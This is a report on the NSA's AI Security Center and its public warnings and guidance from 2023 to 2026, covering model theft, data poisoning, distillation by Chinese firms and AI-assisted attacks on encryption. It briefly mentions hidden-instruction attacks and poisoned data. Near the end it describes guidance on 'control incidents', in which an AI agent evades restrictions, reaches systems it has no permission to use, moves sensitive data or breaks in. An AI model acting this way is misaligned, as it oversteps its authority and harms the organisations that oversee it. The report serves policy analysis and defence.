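The most serious report came on 4 December, when American officials told The New York Times that they were quite confident Chinese-affiliated hackers had broken into an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse public information. Hackers had also recently broken into the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database used by police across the country. According to *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (Inquisitr, 2026), the officials thought the hackers had probably used Artex, an AI tool. *China-Linked Hackers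 Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) lists the Department of Agriculture as another victim. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an Atlantic Council fellow who said that China's hackers are "often some of the first" to use new tools.

These officials were more confident about who the hackers were than about the tool, and they did not say how much of the work it had done. If they were right, Chinese hackers had used a freely available AI program against some of the organisations Nakasone had in mind, and his view holds only in a narrower form. The known attacks were fast and fairly crude, and nobody had publicly shown a foreign state using AI as capable as the best American models. But by December hackers were clearly using AI agents in real intrusions, and officials and security companies had linked some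 of those attacks to China.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December the NSA issued a joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency about a different danger, the effect of AI on encryption. Much of the encryption that protects messages, payments and passwords depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. The newest American models had begun to solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve, and their makers had told the government of discoveries that affected "some cryptography currently in use".

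The three agencies concluded that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. This wording does not rule out a threat that is immediate but limited, or one that is widespread but not immediate. They also predicted, without giving a date, the "inevitable widespread use" of such AI, including by criminals and America's adversaries. American companies made the discoveries, and the agencies did not say that a foreign state had already done so.

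The NSA's advice to government agencies sounded more alarming. It described the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Quantum computers could break much of today's encryption if they become large enough. The government was already moving to "post-quantum" algorithms, which rest on different mathematical problems, and President Trump had signed an order in June to speed this up. The two statements are consistent if the danger lies mostly in the future, but they give very different impressions.

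The next day The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. It wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request by 4 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

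*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency was worried because Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work and use it to make progress of its own, and a pause would at least leave less to steal. Joyce had named China as a likely thief of American AI in 2023, but these officials feared the theft of one particular line of research.

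OpenAI and Anthropic replied in a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused their work when the government asked.

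Outside experts urged calm, saying they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). The NSA gave a reason for haste that does not depend on AI. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read once quantum computers can break the encryption, and new algorithms cannot protect data they have already copied.

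## How the warnings shaped the NSA's AI Security Center, 2023 to 2026

In late 2026, intelligence officials worried that China would steal American research on breaking encryption. Joyce had discussed the theft of American technology in April 2023, when an audience member at his CSIS talk asked whether the NSA had seen more attempts to steal from American AI companies such as OpenAI. Joyce would not discuss specific threats, but he said China and others had gone after American advances in materials science, chemicals and batteries to save themselves the cost of developing them. He saw "no reason that there's not a major focus on getting those models", according to the CSIS transcript. He expected China to use both human spies and hackers to catch up wherever the United States was ahead.

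This was a sensible inference from China's record, but Joyce never answered the question of whether attempts had increased. He reasoned the same way about TikTok later in the talk. When Lewis mentioned people who saw no evidence that the app's owners were doing anything bad, Joyce replied that nobody needed a smoking gun when the adversary had a loaded one. This kind of argument can justify precautions, but it doesn't show how much theft is happening.

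### Nakasone's announcement

Matishak reports in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* that the NSA and Cyber Command had each just finished a review of how they would use AI when Nakasone announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023. Nakasone said the NSA's study had found a "clear need" to focus on AI security. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune, the study also identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge. The center therefore grew partly out of the agency's plans to use AI itself, since relying on AI would require the agency to examine how it could fail, regardless of what China was doing.

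In his speech, however, Nakasone put foreign states first. *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023) reports his warning that adversaries who had stolen American intellectual property for decades would try to "co-opt" American advances in AI and "corrupt" the country's use of them. With "co-opt" he repeated Joyce's warning about theft, and by "corrupt" he meant sabotage, which Joyce had touched on at the RSA Conference when he spoke of attempts to manipulate AI models. Nakasone also expected foreign states to start looking for weaknesses in American and allied AI systems. These were all forecasts, and the reports of the speech contain no example of a stolen or sabotaged model.

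Nakasone defined AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". A model can learn the wrong thing if someone plants false material in its training data. It can do the wrong thing if an attacker hides instructions in a document that it reads for its user. A model that has seen secret information can reveal it to someone who asks in the right way. Nakasone also listed the theft of models as a danger. His definition covered failures that involve no foreign state, and even some that involve no attacker.

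The center was to bring together the NSA's existing AI security work. It would draw on foreign intelligence to develop best practices, testing methods and ways of assessing risk for national security systems and the companies that supply the military. It would work with industry, national laboratories, universities, other government agencies and selected foreign partners. Nakasone placed it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, a sensible choice because private companies own the models that he feared China would steal. He did not say who would lead the center or how large it would be.

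### Guidance against theft and tampering

In April 2024 the center and allied American and foreign security agencies published its first guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. Among other dangers, it addressed the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, which is the saving Joyce thought China was after. The agencies advised organisations to keep weights in isolated storage and restrict the software that can reach them. To guard against sabotage, they also recommended digital signatures and similar checks, which show whether anyone has altered a model before it goes into use.

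Haugh gave his own account of the center that September, at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington. According to the Defense Department's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*, he named two concerns: protecting intellectual property and "defending those models to ensure that they're being used properly". The first was about theft. The second was vaguer, because improper use could mean tampering with a model or just asking it for a phishing email. Haugh also said that the NSA helps the government understand the risk of AI in the hands of adversaries. This was close to the hacking and influence warnings, but he was describing the role of the whole agency, not specifically the center.

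In May 2025 the center and its partners published *AI Data Security*, which deals mainly with the poisoning of training data. Many large datasets are lists of web addresses rather than stored copies of the pages, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list, change what appears there and wait for a developer to download it. The agencies recommended that developers record where their data comes from and use cryptographic checks to detect changes. They also covered data drift, in which a model gets worse without any attack because the world no longer resembles the data it learned from.

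The advice in both papers works against criminals and dishonest employees as well as foreign spies. An organisation can follow it without knowing whether China has ever tried to poison a dataset. The papers did not establish how accurate Nakasone's forecasts had been.

### The distillation advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of copying the abilities of American models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful, because the new model can learn the steps as well as the result. Distillation does not require the strong model's weights, so it differs from the theft that the April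 2024 guidance was meant to prevent, but it can save the copier much of the same expense.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that the campaigns have involved "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024. A token is a word or part of a word. The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes that knowing about the campaigns is different from directing them, and that the agencies called even this knowledge only likely. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* makes the stronger claim that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice.

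The White House had raised the issue before the three agencies did. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, its head of science and technology policy, sent federal agencies a memo describing "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). CyberScoop reports that in June he accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, an accusation the three agencies repeated in September. The advisory fits what Joyce had expected, but also a policy the White House had been pursuing for months.

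The agencies made three recommendations to American AI companies:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use.
2. Subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is worth less.
3. Share intelligence with other model makers, cloud companies and resellers, since each sees only part of a campaign.

The second is the most contentious. The Next Web objects that a company will sometimes suspect the wrong customer, who will then get worse answers and have no way of knowing it. The agencies suggested telling legitimate researchers, but this would do little for an ordinary business that happens to send many requests.

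### Dates that do not fit

The agencies list the American models that each company used, so outsiders can check some of the details. They say DeepSeek drew on 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) dates the original V3 to December 2024 and R1 to January 2025, before at least eight of the 12 existed. The claim can be correct only if the agencies also meant the later versions of both models.

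| DeepSeek version | Released | Listed American models available by then |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | No others |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | Also Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Also Claude Sonnet 4 and previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Also Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Also Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

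The table omits "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" because OpenAI released no models with those exact names. The agencies probably meant GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025.

Even on the generous reading, four of the American models appeared after the last version of R1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not fit the stated period either. Anthropic released it on 29 September 2025 (Epoch AI, *Claude Sonnet 4.5*; Nolan 2025, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5*). DeepSeek released an experimental V3.2 the same day, so the first version it could have trained much on Sonnet 4.5's output was the final V3.2 in December. Either the agencies got the end of the period wrong, or their list includes models that DeepSeek used later or for some other purpose.

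This matters most for the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it excludes the cost of distilled data. The figure, which had alarmed American investors, comes from the technical report on the original V3. Of the models on the list, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available in time to help with that version. DeepSeek may well have distilled those two, but the other models on the list add almost no support for the agencies' claim. DeepSeek also said in the report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

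The Moonshot AI list has smaller flaws. Its 18 entries include one Google model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and as "Nano Banana". Another entry is a small OpenAI model that anyone can download for free, so it is a poor example of a "restricted" capability. The agencies also mention that MiniMax staff used Claude Code to write and review software, which is ordinary use of a coding tool and need not involve distillation.

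These mistakes suggest that nobody checked the lists carefully, and they make it harder to take the rest on trust, but they do not clear the companies. The agencies do not explain how they connected the requests to DeepSeek or to the training of a particular model.

They also inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". The volume alone does not prove this, because DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even 10 billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of that. But a small amount of good data can have a large effect late in training, when a model learns how to reason and answer. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1, to make much smaller models far better at reasoning.

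Anthropic had better information than most because it could see the requests to its own models. Jacob Klein, who leads its work on threats, told Fox News that the company could not precisely quantify how much the Chinese laboratories had gained, though he called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial". If Anthropic could not measure the gains precisely, the agencies should have given more support for their confident wording about the "core".

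### China's defence

China's Commerce Ministry replied on 9 September. A spokesperson called distillation a common, neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) add that the ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. They also complain that the agencies provided no evidence. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

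The Chinese side is right that distillation is standard practice, and the American agencies themselves called it "legitimate and useful". They complained that these companies had broken the terms on which American developers offer their models, which the ministry's defence of distillation does not address. The ministry's charge of a double standard has more force because, as CyberScoop notes, American AI companies face lawsuits from writers, artists and publishers who accuse them of training on copyrighted work without permission.

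In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) sided with the agencies in a joint report, finding that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". It also found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

The agencies also connected distillation with the NSA's older warnings. According to Chen and Li, the agencies argued that distillation could strengthen China's military and its cyberattacks. A copied model might help a hacker, but paying customers could also use the American models on the lists. Hackers had already used Claude directly in the campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025.

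### A new name and an uncertain place

By the time of the advisory, the NSA was reorganizing. In September 2026 Rudd told his staff that five "mission centers" covering China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence would replace the existing directorates, according to people who spoke anonymously to Matishak. Rudd gave the agency 30 days to make the changes. In *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, DiMolfetta (2026) expected them to begin in October. The new centers were to be fully working by January 2027.

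Matishak's sources attributed the China and AI mission centers to Rudd's wish to get intelligence to soldiers on the battlefield faster, rather than to the warnings. The AI mission center is also different from the AI Security Center of 2023 and much larger, and it may have more to do with using AI than with securing it. The sources did not know what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which the NSA's website still listed in October as the AI Security Center's parent.

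By then the website called the AI Security Center the Super Intelligence Security Center. The change followed a government-wide switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", a term some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). The September advisory had still used the old term. Because the switch was government-wide, the new name is not evidence of how the NSA saw the threat from China.

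On 20 October, the renamed center published guidance on "control incidents" with CISA and other organizations, including a center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In a control incident, an AI agent takes a significant real-world action that its user did not intend. According to the NSA (2026) press release, an agent might get around restrictions and contact a system it has no permission to use, move sensitive data elsewhere, or find a flaw and break in through it. The guidance gives ten practices for preparing for, noticing, containing and reporting such incidents, especially while a company is testing a model.

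Here the danger comes from the organisation's own AI, though an intruder from China might do all the same things to a network. This still falls under Nakasone's definition, since an agent that breaks into the wrong computer is "doing the wrong thing", but it has little to do with the adversaries he discussed in the same speech.

### Which warnings mattered

The link between the center and the warnings about theft and sabotage is well documented. When Nakasone announced the center, he gave both as reasons for it, and its guidance of 2024 and 2025 dealt with both. The center's visible work has dealt little with phishing and election influence, the subjects of most of the NSA's early public warnings about AI. The guidance protects AI systems from attackers, but securing a chatbot does not protect people from phishing emails that an attacker writes with it. The guidance also did not cover the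 foreign AI for breaking into networks that Kosiba described in August 2026.

The NSA had other ways to handle those problems. It published advice on deepfakes with the FBI and CISA in September 2023, about two weeks before Nakasone's speech, and Cyber Command already worked on foreign interference in elections. The center's narrow focus may reflect a division of labour rather than a lack of concern about phishing.

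It is harder to say whether the warnings caused the center or only helped to explain it to the public. The NSA was already responsible for securing the military's most sensitive systems, and the armed forces were putting AI into them, so it would probably have needed specialists even if China had shown no interest in American models. Neither the study behind the center nor the intelligence assessments that Joyce and Nakasone had read are public. These documents could show whether the center was a response to actual thefts of AI models before September 2023 or a precaution based only on the argument from batteries and chemicals that Joyce gave at CSIS.
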